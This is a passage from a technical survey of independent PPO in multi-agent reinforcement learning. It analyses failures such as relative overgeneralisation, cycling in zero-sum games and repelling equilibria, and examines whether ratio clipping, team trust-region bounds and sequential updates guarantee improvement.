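| Updates | Probability of a2 | Probability of b2 | Probability of the best pair | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 11% | −3.4 |
| 1 | 59% | 52% | 5% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 66% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 0.7% | 3.7 |

The team's reward rises with every update while the probability of the best joint action falls almost to zero. The learners eventually leave (a2, b2). Once A chooses a2 more than 92% of the time and splits the rest evenly, b1 becomes better for B than b2, because b1 earns 6 against a2 and b2 earns 5. Once B chooses b1 more than about 83% of the time and b2 otherwise, a1 becomes better for A than a2. The agents end up at (a1, b1), which earns 7. Neither can improve on that by changing its action alone, and an agent that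 switches alone to its half of the best pair gets −30.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average payoff over what the partner currently does, so an action that is acceptable with many partner actions beats one that is excellent with the right partner action. Claus and Boutilier's independent Q-learners also moved from (a2, b2) through (a2, b1) to (a1, b1).

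The problem arises because the two policies randomise independently and gradient ascent responds only to the effects of small changes. The softmax makes a late recovery even harder, since an action's gradient is proportional to its current probability. By the time the partner's behaviour has made a0 worthwhile, A may hardly ever choose it. Separate learning is not really the cause. Because the common reward is the potential, a single optimiser that controlled both policies and followed the exact gradient of the team's reward would make the same updates. A perfect critic wouldn't help either, because these gradients are already exact.

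IPPO also settled on a suboptimal joint action when Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) tested it on the climbing game in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. The agents shared networks and played episodes of 25 steps. They scored 175 in all five runs, exactly 7 per step, while the best joint action would have earned 275.

They also tested Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. Two joint actions earn 10, a safe one earns 2, and two attempts at coordination that fail cost a penalty $k$:

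$$\begin{bmatrix} k & 0 & 10\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ 10 & 0 & k\end{bmatrix}$$

Against a partner that chooses actions uniformly at random, each risky action earns $(10+k)/3$ on average and the safe action earns $2/3$, so the safe action looks better at the start whenever $k$ is below −8. The results of Papoudakis and colleagues fit this calculation. IPPO scored the maximum of 250 with no penalty, but only 50, or 2 per step, at each of the four penalties from −25 to −100.

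Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found IPPO prone to relative overgeneralisation in a larger task, a version of Stag Hunt with a penalty of −2. They saw no sign of the problem in their StarCraft battles. They suggest that because a battle lasts many steps, the team can break one difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. Good StarCraft scores are therefore weak evidence that IPPO will do well in a task that penalises an agent for doing its half of a joint action unless its partner acts at the same time.

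### Opposed interests: learning goes round in circles

Matching pennies is the simplest game of pure conflict. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 1 shows heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is

$$u = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

and player 2's is $-u$. The only equilibrium is $p=q=0.5$. Any other habit is open to exploitation: a player who shows heads 80% of the time loses 0.6 per round to an opponent who has noticed.

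Let each player learn one number, $x$ or $y$, and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $q = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. For a learning process with very small steps, the exact gradients give

$$\dot x = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot y = -2q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Suppose that $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$. Player 2 can profit from mismatching, so $q$ falls. Once $q$ is below 0.5, player 1 does better with tails, so $p$ falls too. When $p$ passes 0.5, player 2 turns back towards heads, and player 1 later follows.

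To find out whether these swings shrink, consider the quantity

$$E = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

It has its minimum of 8 at the equilibrium and grows as either player becomes more predictable. Since $\dot p = p(1-p)\,\dot x$, and similarly for $q$, its rate of change is

$$\dot E = \frac{2p-1}{p^2(1-p)^2}\,\dot p + \frac{2q-1}{q^2(1-q)^2}\,\dot q = 2(2p-1)(2q-1) - 2(2q-1)(2p-1) = 0$$

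So $E$ never changes. Players that start at (0.8, 0.5), where $E=10.25$, pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) and return exactly to their starting point. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proved that such closed loops are typical when two players compete through smooth functions of their parameters and the underlying game is like matching pennies. With more actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the path can be more complicated but keeps returning close to its starting point.

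Real learning takes finite steps, which make the agents spiral away from the equilibrium. In terms of the learned numbers, $E = 4 + 2\cosh x + 2\cosh y$, so the curves of constant $E$ are convex closed loops. A gradient step moves along the tangent to the loop at the current point, so it ends outside the loop, where $E$ is higher. From (0.8, 0.5), one step with a learning rate of 1 lowers $q$ to 0.43 and raises $E$ from 10.25 to 10.34. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) proves more generally that if a continuous learning process conserves a quantity with convex level sets, finite steps can never lower it. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. Near the equilibrium, the distance from it grows by about 8% per full circle at a learning rate of 0.1, and more than doubles at a learning rate of 1.

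A reward curve can fail to show this cycling. Over a full circle, each player's average payoff is 0, the same as at the equilibrium, although a new opponent could exploit either policy at almost any moment. Each player's average probability of heads is also exactly 0.5, so averaging the policies over training solves this game. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) reports the same convergence of averages for actor-critic learners. But averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, and learning an average policy can require storing a lot of old data. Self-play methods that keep past versions as opponents are a more common remedy.

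### An entropy bonus damps the circling

PPO's optional entropy bonus changes the outcome in matching pennies. Add $\tau$ times the entropy of its own policy to each player's objective, where $\tau$ is the entropy coefficient. The derivative of player 1's entropy with respect to $x$ is $-x\,p(1-p)$, which always pulls $x$ back towards zero. The learning process becomes

$$\dot x = p(1-p)\big[2(2q-1) - \tau x\big], \qquad \dot y = q(1-q)\big[-2(2p-1) - \tau y\big]$$

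The terms from the game still cancel in $\dot E$, leaving

$$\dot E = -\tau\big[x(2p-1) + y(2q-1)\big]$$

Since $x$ and $2p-1$ have the same sign, as do $y$ and $2q-1$, the right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. With very small steps, any positive entropy coefficient makes the circles shrink until both players choose each action half the time.

With finite steps, the bonus has to overcome the outward spiral. For players already close to the equilibrium, the table gives their distance from it after one full circle divided by their distance before.

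| Learning rate | No entropy bonus | $\tau = 0.01$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishingly small | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.18 |

For small $\tau$, the learning rate must stay below about $8\tau$ for the circles to shrink. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 is therefore too weak at a learning rate of 0.1. (These learning rates apply to exact gradients on a single number per player, and say nothing directly about suitable rates for a neural network.)

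Matching pennies makes the entropy bonus look better than it is, because the game's equilibrium happens to be the most random policy. If the equilibrium were 80:20, the bonus would still damp the circling, but the players would settle some distance from the equilibrium, and a larger coefficient would increase that distance. Shrinking the bonus over training can reduce this error, but it also weakens the damping later on.

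Regularisation also helps in larger games. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that two decentralised policy-gradient methods with regularisation reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, including games whose objectives are not simple sums of rewards. Each player needs only an inexact estimate of its own gradient and does not have to reveal its policy. But while IPPO's players update simultaneously, the first method nests one player's learning inside the other's, and the second has the players take turns updating.

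### Unequal learning rates in zero-sum games

Letting one player learn much faster can also stabilise a two-player contest. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player effectively does gradient ascent on its worst-case return. In matching pennies, if the slow player chooses heads with probability $p$, that worst case is $-|2p-1|$, which is highest at $p=0.5$.

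The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the policies it passes through. Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the players learn $p$ and $q$ directly, as in the theorem, with each update cut off at 0 and 1, and player 2 learns a hundred times faster. With very small steps, player 1 ends up within 0.05 of the equilibrium, while player 2 keeps swinging between always heads and always tails. A second run with the roles reversed gives a near-equilibrium policy for player 2.

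The cut-off at 0 and 1 matters because without it, as with sigmoid policies, a slow player that starts at 0.8 returns to 0.8 on every cycle when steps are very small, however fast its opponent learns. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) examined softmax players in matching pennies and likewise found that unequal rates stretch the paths in the faster player's direction without moving the rest points. Daskalakis and colleagues left softmax policies for future work, along with the question of whether the policies of players with equal learning rates can reach the equilibrium, rather than only their averages.

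The theorem also requires a very large gap between the learning rates. The slow rate scales as $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast one as $\epsilon^{6}$, so for an error of $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the fast rate is about 32,000 times the slow one. The players have to agree in advance who will be the slow one, which is a small departure from full independence. The theorem gives no guarantee for standard IPPO, where all agents normally have the same learning rate.

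*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) presents a method for zero-sum games in which players see only part of the state. The method updates policies to lower the dual gap, the total that the players could gain by switching to their best replies. The gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and the paper proves that the method converges to the set of equilibria. Agents that only follow their own gradients have no such common quantity to lower, as the constant $E$ in matching pennies shows.

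### Mixed motives: an equilibrium can repel its learners

Most games are neither potential games nor zero-sum, and in these games learners can fail to reach an equilibrium even if they start right next to it. Suppose that two agents each choose a number, and each does best by choosing twice the other's. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by moving alone. But if both drift to 0.1, each then does best by choosing 0.2, and once both have moved there, 0.4. Each agent always has a single best choice given the other's, but their reactions to each other drive them away from the equilibrium.

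*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that learners can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium even when they start near it. The paper studies a standard family of control problems in which several players steer one system, whose next state is a linear function of the current state and their actions. Each player tries to minimize a quadratic cost and learns a rule that makes its action proportional to the state. Every rest point in these games is a Nash equilibrium, so learners that settle have found one. But some equilibria attract learners from a few directions and repel them from the rest, so a random start near such an equilibrium almost never leads to it.

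To see how common these cases are, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player systems for each of many cost and control settings. The share with a repelling equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25% across settings. They then simulated two of these games from starting points close to the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and settled into a repeating cycle.

These cycles are a worse problem than those in matching pennies because they persist with arbitrarily small steps, and averaging the policies over a cycle did not produce an equilibrium. Zero-sum games of the same type can't have repelling equilibria. The 25% figure covers only one narrow way of generating small games, but it does mean that the failure can occur without a specially constructed game.

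*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that some equilibria do attract their learners, whatever the game. In a strict equilibrium, every agent plays deterministically and would lose by any deviation. Agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with high probability, even with noisy gradients estimated from complete episodes. They reach it after finitely many updates if the step that keeps their policies valid probabilities is changed slightly. A weaker condition, that the agents' combined gradients point back towards the equilibrium strongly enough, also guarantees convergence, but more slowly.

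In the climbing game, the theorem applies to both the best pair (a0, b0) and the inferior pair (a1, b1), because both are strict equilibria. The agents' starting policies determine which one they reach. Matching pennies fails even the weaker condition, because the combined gradients near the equilibrium are perpendicular to the direction toward the equilibrium.

Probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes that computing one is intractable even in one-shot games with many players and arbitrary rewards. Efficient algorithms with guarantees therefore aim for a weaker solution, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of joint play where no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. Giannou and colleagues point out that such results usually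 describe average play over training, whereas a developer normally deploys the final policies.

### What carries over to PPO

Clipping does not change where exact learning can come to rest. At the start of each round, every probability ratio is 1, and the gradient of the clipped objective is the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L_i^{\text{CLIP}}\Big|_{\theta_i=\theta_{i,\text{old}}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid o_i)\,A_i\big]$$

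If this gradient is zero for every agent, no policy changes, the ratios stay at 1, and clipping has no effect. If it is nonzero for some agent, that agent's first small step is the same as it would be without clipping, so clipping can't create a new rest point. When steps are small, clipping also can't turn a repelling equilibrium into an attracting one, because the ratios near the equilibrium stay well inside the clipping range.

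The experiments in *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) are consistent with this argument. Two players learned matching pennies with a related method that puts a hard limit on how far each policy can move per update. They diverged from the equilibrium at every limit tried, while a method that accounted for the opponent's simultaneous update converged. Clipping can still change the path the agents take, and therefore which of several equilibria they reach, especially when PPO runs many epochs on each batch. Unlike clipping, the entropy bonus moves the rest points themselves.

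These theorems rely on several assumptions that an actual IPPO run does not meet. The main convergence proofs for potential games and zero-sum games treat a policy as a table with separate probabilities for each state. In a neural network, one weight affects the agent's behaviour in many situations, so a zero gradient no longer implies a best reply. Flokas and colleagues proved that the functions mapping parameters to behaviour can create rest points that are not equilibria of the underlying game, and that learners can get stuck at them from a non-negligible share of starting points.

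The sampled-gradient results of Leonardos, Daskalakis, Giannou and their colleagues also assume that agents use complete episode returns, which give the correct gradient on average. But PPO usually relies partly on a learned critic, whose errors can push the agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached.

Most of the proofs also assume that every agent sees the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* drops this assumption but requires that each agent's actions influence only its own part of the state, so that agents affect one another only through rewards. StarCraft and Hanabi don't meet this condition, because a StarCraft unit that kills an enemy changes what its teammates face next, and a Hanabi player who gives a hint changes what a partner knows.

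## Why does clipping help, and does it guarantee improvement?

Clipping can't change the policies at which exact learning stops, but IPPO performed poorly without it in StarCraft tests. The usual explanation is that clipping limits how far all the agents' policies move in one round, so each agent's learning problem changes only a little before the agent can adapt. Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem meant to guarantee improvement. Their experiments suggest that large simultaneous updates are harmful, but the theorem provides no guarantee at ordinary discount factors.

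### IPPO without clipping

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO with and without clipping on six StarCraft maps. Their standard version clipped both the policy's probability ratios and the changes in the critic's predictions, with a range of 0.2. When they removed both kinds of clipping, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic as well helped on only some maps, such as corridor and MMM2.

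Clipping seems to do more than slow learning down. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this by lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version, which did not bring the expected gains. A lower learning rate shrinks every update in the same proportion, whereas clipping removes the gradient only from samples whose probabilities have already moved far. The researchers suggest that clipping blocks updates that would be catastrophic for performance, and so protects the agents from some forms of non-stationarity.

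However, their settings left clipping little room to act. They collected each batch from eight parallel copies of the game, usually over 128 time steps, and split it into minibatches, with one gradient step for each. On the corridor map, a minibatch held 3,072 samples. That is more than the 8 × 128 = 1,024 time steps in the batch, so each agent's experience must have counted as separate samples. The number of gradient steps per batch then follows from the published settings:

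| Map | Agents | Samples per batch | Minibatch size | Epochs | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 |
| corridor | 6 | 6,144 | 3,072 | 1 | 2 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 5,120 | 2,560 | 1 | 2 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 10,240 | 2,560 | 4 | 16 |

Eight of the 17 maps in their list of settings, including corridor and MMM2, have exactly two steps. Every ratio equals 1 at the first step, so policy clipping can affect only the second. With a single epoch, each sample is used in only one step, so the second step uses samples that the policy has not yet trained on. Clipping removes such a sample's gradient only if the first step moved the sampled action's probability by more than 20% in the direction that gradient would move it. On 2s_vs_1sc, policy clipping cannot have any effect.

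On maps like these, training made only one pass over the data, so clipping can't have helped by restraining repeated passes over old data. It could still have helped by limiting occasional large updates. Without clipping, a sample's weight in the gradient is proportional to its ratio, so an action whose probability tripled in the first step counts three times as much in the second. Over thousands of rounds, a few such jumps might do lasting damage. The paper doesn't report how many samples clipping affected, which would help show whether it played this role. The calculation assumes that the runs without clipping used the same settings as the main runs.

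### A possible effect through the critic

Clipping the policy may also help the critic estimate returns more accurately. In *Investigating Ratio Clipping in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ellis, Sun and Whiteson studied four predators that have to surround a randomly moving prey on a 4×4 grid. The team loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 for a catch. They compared PPO with actor-critic learners without clipping, using several kinds of local and central critic. PPO did better with every kind, and its critics were less biased. The researchers suggest that clipping the policy makes returns more predictable, which would reduce the errors that arise when a critic's estimates lag behind changes in co-players.

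They also proved that limiting how much policies change limits how much values change. The result uses the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose the divergence between each agent's old and new policies is at most $\delta$. In a game with $N$ agents, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than $H\sqrt{2\delta HN}$. Values in such a game can't differ by more than $H$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below $1/(2HN)$.

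For four agents and 50 steps, that limit is 0.0025. An agent that raises the probability of one of two actions from 50% to 60%, which a clipping range of 0.2 permits, already has a divergence of 0.020. The theorem therefore shows the direction of the effect but does not cover updates of ordinary size.

A more direct test clipped the critic's updates but not the policy's. This improved the actor-critic learner on most of eight StarCraft maps, nearly all of them easy. PPO's benefit may therefore come partly from a steadier critic, although the experiment doesn't show how much.

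### The guarantee for a single agent

The theory behind clipping comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 method that PPO simplifies. When a policy changes, the agent visits different states, so data from the old policy can't show exactly how well the new one will do. TRPO's central theorem, which Sun and colleagues take as their starting point, limits the error:

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; S - \gamma\xi\left(\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)^2$$

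Here $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ are the true expected returns of the old and new policies. The predicted gain $S$ is an estimate of their difference, based on the old policy's advantages in the states that the old policy visits. The last term is the penalty for relying on that estimate, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

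The theorem is useful because, for small changes, the predicted gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$. Halving the update halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so if the gradient is not zero, a small enough update is certain to help.

"Small enough" is very small, though. The predicted gain can't exceed $2\xi\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, because the absolute differences in action probabilities sum to at most $2\alpha$ and no advantage exceeds $\xi$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this gives:

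| Policy change $\alpha$ | Largest possible predicted gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20\,\xi$ | $396\,\xi$ |
| 0.01 | $2\,\xi$ | $3.96\,\xi$ |
| 0.001 | $0.2\,\xi$ | $0.04\,\xi$ |

The gain can exceed the penalty only when $\alpha$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005. For an agent with two equally likely actions, this means the probability of one action can rise from 50% to at most 50.5%, whereas a clipping range of 0.2 allows it to rise to 60%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover PPO's usual updates, even with one agent and perfect advantages. It gives a reason to limit the size of an update but doesn't justify any particular limit.

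### From one agent to a team

The same theorem covers a cooperative team if a central program treats the team as a single agent. The policy is then the joint policy, the advantage depends on every agent's actions, and PPO clips the joint ratio, which is the product of the agents' individual ratios. Sun and colleagues call this version Joint Ratio PPO.

IPPO clips each agent's ratio separately, and the theorem doesn't carry over, because its proof assumes that co-players stay fixed during the update.

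Sun and colleagues therefore derived a new bound for cooperative agents, using their split of the change in an agent's environment into one part per agent. It limits the change in agent $i$'s return:

$$J_i^{\text{new}} - J_i^{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_{ij} - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}, \qquad \alpha=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j$$

The term $U_{ij}$ is the predicted effect of agent $j$'s update on agent $i$, including agent $i$'s own update when $j=i$. It contains agent $j$'s separate probability ratio, as IPPO's objective does. The average total variation distance between agent $j$'s old and new policies is $\alpha_j$. Strictly, each $U_{ij}$ is defined for a team in which agents 1 to $j-1$ already have their new policies. An ordinary batch doesn't contain data from such a team, so the practical algorithm uses the batch it has, which introduces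 some bias.

The number of agents might matter for clipping because of the sum in $\alpha$. If no action's ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, an agent can raise each action's probability by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its old value, so the total variation distance between the agent's old and new policies can't exceed $\epsilon$. With $N$ agents, the sum can reach $N\epsilon$. A clipping range of 0.1 then permits a summed change of up to 0.5 for 5 agents and 2.7 for 27. Keeping the limit at 0.5 with 27 agents would require a range of about 0.019.

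The total variation distance between two joint policies cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 2.7 on the sum doesn't constrain the team's joint behaviour. Small changes by each agent can also produce a large joint ratio. If each agent's ratio for its chosen action is 1.1, the joint ratio is about 1.6 for 5 agents and 13 for 27.

### How far the policies moved in practice

This calculation assumes that clipping keeps every ratio inside its range, which it doesn't. On a map with five agents, Sun and colleagues recorded ratios above 1.2 with a clipping range of 0.1, and up to 1.6 with a range of 0.3. The ratios spread further with more epochs, and more slowly when the range was small.

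Clipping still greatly limited how much the policies changed. In a first round of updates with 100 epochs, the average total variation distances all stayed below 0.2 with a clipping range of 0.1, but spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8 without clipping. If clipping had actually kept the ratios within its range, the limit would have been 0.1 rather than 0.2.

Smaller policy changes also coincided with better learning. On four maps, a clipping range of 0.1 gave the highest returns throughout, while learning soon stalled with ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, especially with 10 and 27 agents. This is consistent with large teams needing a tighter limit. But the maps differ in more than team size, and too large a clipping range can also hurt a single agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other agents.

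Clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping separate ratios on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. The gap was already present at a clipping range of 0.1 and was larger at 0.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that dividing the permitted change evenly among agents may be inefficient. The gap may also arise because the same range limits a joint ratio much more strictly. If 27 agents all move in the direction that a sample favours, each can raise its ratio by only about 0.35% before the product reaches 1.1. Joint Ratio PPO also uses a centralised advantage estimate, which may account for some of the gap.

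Joint clipping also has drawbacks. Once the joint ratio passes the limit, the sample's gradient becomes zero for every agent, even those whose policies have hardly changed. Two large changes can also cancel in the product, as when one ratio is 1.5 and another is 0.67. Finally, the learner must know every agent's action probabilities, so joint clipping cannot be used when agents have to learn separately.

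*JointPPO* (Liu and Liu, 2024) took centralisation further by using a single network that receives all the agents' observations and chooses their actions one after another, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. PPO then clips the ratio for the whole sequence. On one very hard StarCraft map, increasing the number of epochs improved the final result up to the point where training collapsed, and a larger clipping range made the result worse. Updates therefore still need to be limited even when centralised control removes non-stationarity.

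### Why the team bound is never positive

A lower bound guarantees improvement only when it is above zero. Sun and colleagues write that their theorem is useful for sufficiently small $\alpha$, but they don't compare the sizes of its two terms, although the definitions in their appendix are enough to do so.

Each $U_{ij}$ adds up the differences between agent $j$'s new and old action probabilities, weighted by advantages. The absolute differences sum to twice the total variation distance and no advantage exceeds $\xi$, so $U_{ij}$ is at most $2\xi\alpha_j$. Summed over all agents, the predicted gain is at most $2\xi\alpha$. Comparing the penalty with this maximum gives

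$$\frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha/(1-\gamma)}{2\xi\alpha} = \frac{N\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is $99N$ times the largest possible gain, which is 495 times for 5 agents and 2,673 times for 27. Smaller steps don't help, because the size of the update cancels out of this ratio. The bound could be positive only if $\gamma$ were below $1/(N+1)$, or one sixth for 5 agents. At any usual discount factor, leaving every policy unchanged maximises the bound.

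The appendix also shows which step weakens the bound. The error in the predicted gain is the product of the change in which states the agent visits and the change in action probabilities weighted by advantages. Both factors shrink with the size of the update, so their product should shrink with the square of that size, as in the single-agent theorem. But the proof replaces the second factor with its largest possible value, $\xi$, which leaves a penalty proportional to $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$.

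Restoring the missing factor would not complete the proof, because another step is wrong in general. The proof measures how a co-player's update affects agent $i$ by evaluating the co-player's policy on agent $i$'s observation and action, but the co-player acts on its own observation and chooses its own action. If agent $i$'s next observation depends only on its partner's action, a change in the partner's policy changes what agent $i$ observes next. The formula gives no change, because agent $i$'s action doesn't affect that observation and the differences in probability sum to zero.

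In the StarCraft experiments, clipping kept the agents' policies closer to their old ones, and the runs with small policy changes learned better. But there is no proof that a clipped IPPO update improves the team's return.

### When simultaneous updates help and when they hurt

A valid guarantee exists for simultaneous updates by agents with a common reward, but it covers only very small steps. The total variation distance between the old and new joint policies is at most the sum of the agents' individual distances, so the single-agent theorem applies to the whole team with the sum of the agents' largest changes in place of $\alpha$. At $\gamma=0.99$, that sum has to stay below about 0.005 even in the best case, which is 0.001 per agent in a team of five and 0.0002 in a team of 27. A clipping range of 0.1 permits changes about 100 and 500 times as large, respectively.

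This version also assumes that an estimate of the gain from the joint update is available. In IPPO, each agent estimates the gain from its own update with its co-players' policies held fixed, and adding these estimates ignores how the updates interact. For very small steps the interaction is negligible, which is why exact gradient ascent works in games with a common reward.

For larger steps the interaction can turn individual gains into a joint loss. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents that each choose a number and receive the product of the two numbers. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and learns the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and a trust region lets each mean move by at most 1 per update. The expected reward is the product of the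 means:

| Update | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Only agent 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Agent 1 moves up because agent 2's mean is positive, and agent 2 moves down because agent 1's mean is negative. Either move alone would help, but after both moves the means still have opposite signs and are farther from zero. The episode has only one step, so a change in the states visited can't be the cause.

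If both means move by the same amount at once, the expected reward rises if that amount is below 0.5 and falls if it is larger. Limiting each agent's update can therefore prevent the loss, but only if the limit is tight enough for the game. Neither agent can work out the safe limit from its own data, because it depends on what the other agent is about to do.

### Updating one agent at a time

The last row of the table shows another solution. If agent 2 updates after agent 1, it sees that agent 1's mean is now positive and raises its own. Kuba and colleagues turned this into a general method for agents with a common reward.

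The method rests on an exact way of splitting up the joint advantage. Put the agents in any order. The advantage of their joint action equals the advantage of agent 1's action, plus what agent 2's action adds once agent 1's is known, and so on:

$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_N) = A_1(s,a_1) + A_2(s,a_1,a_2) + \dots + A_N(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$$

Each agent in turn maximises its own term minus a penalty for changing its policy, taking into account the updates that earlier agents have already made. It can always get zero by not changing, so its contribution to the bound is never negative. Kuba and colleagues proved that the team's return therefore never falls from one round to the next. If the agents update in random order, every joint policy that the process keeps returning close to is a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may still give a poor return, as in the climbing game.

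The penalty in this proof is proportional to the KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change when the change is small. Unlike the bound of Sun and colleagues, this bound can be positive for small enough updates.

The agents can use one batch for the whole sequence of updates if each agent weights the samples by the probability ratios of the agents that updated before it. Agent 1 could not make this correction in the shared job because it didn't know its partner's policy.

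Kuba and colleagues built two practical algorithms on this scheme. HATRPO keeps each agent's average KL divergence below a fixed limit, and HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead. Neither follows the proof exactly. The proof's penalty uses the largest KL divergence across all states, which is hard to compute, and the penalty's coefficient at $\gamma=0.99$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. HATRPO did better than HAPPO on almost all of their simulated robot tasks, where each agent controls part of a body. They attribute this to HATRPO's firmer limit, which is closer to the theory.

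Both algorithms also beat IPPO and MAPPO on those tasks, but the IPPO and MAPPO agents shared one network, while the HATRPO and HAPPO agents had separate ones. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of sequential updates and separate networks. On StarCraft, HAPPO only matched MAPPO on the three maps that Kuba and colleagues chose. Liu and Liu found it well behind MAPPO on most of their nine maps, and it never won on the map with 27 agents.

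Sequential updating has several costs:

- Agents have to wait for one another, so a round with 27 agents needs 27 optimisations in a row instead of 27 in parallel.
- Each agent needs the probability ratios of those that went before it, as well as an estimate of the joint advantage.
- The weights multiply across agents, so in a large team a few samples can dominate the later updates.
- The proof requires a common reward. Rival firms have no joint return to protect and no reason to share their probabilities.

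### Sequential updates for language-model agents

Similar methods appeared in 2026 for teams of language models. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains several small models to solve problems together and updates them one at a time. Before each agent's turn, it collects new data from the partly updated team instead of reweighting an old batch. This avoids multiplying ratios, but a team of three needs three rounds of data for one pass through its members, which takes a lot of compute when each sample is a long generated text.

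Xie and colleagues state that their bound certifies steady improvement, but the bound can't be positive unless $\gamma$ is below one half. Its penalty grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and so in proportion to the size of the update, which means the check used above on the team bound applies here too. An agent's predicted gain is at most $2A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times its total variation distance, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. The penalty is at least $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum gain, or 99 times at $\gamma=0.99$. On mathematics problems, trained teams of three 4-billion-parameter models beat a single 32-billion-parameter model by 3.9% on average, which supports the training method as a whole but isn't evidence for the guarantee.

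*SeeUPO* (2026), also about training language-model agents, describes a more general theory called heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. It replaces the KL penalty with any measure of policy change that meets certain conditions, and sequential updates still improve steadily and converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, prove a bound for updating one language model while the others stay fixed. They call the result idealised, and it assumes both a strict limit on KL divergence and a large enough predicted gain. They note that clipping is not equivalent to such a limit and doesn't guarantee steady improvement in general.

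### The theory of single-agent PPO is still incomplete

Clipped PPO lacks a full theory even with one learner. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe the theoretical understanding of PPO as largely open. They found no earlier convergence result that covered reshuffling a batch and reusing it over several epochs, as PPO does.

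Their own proof sets aside the link with trust regions. It treats each round as one correct policy-gradient step followed by steps that become less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They prove that the error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance moved. With exact gradients, $K$ steps per batch, $C$ batches and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, the smallest squared gradient reached during training is at most

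$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta CK} + \frac{\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2G^2}{6}$$

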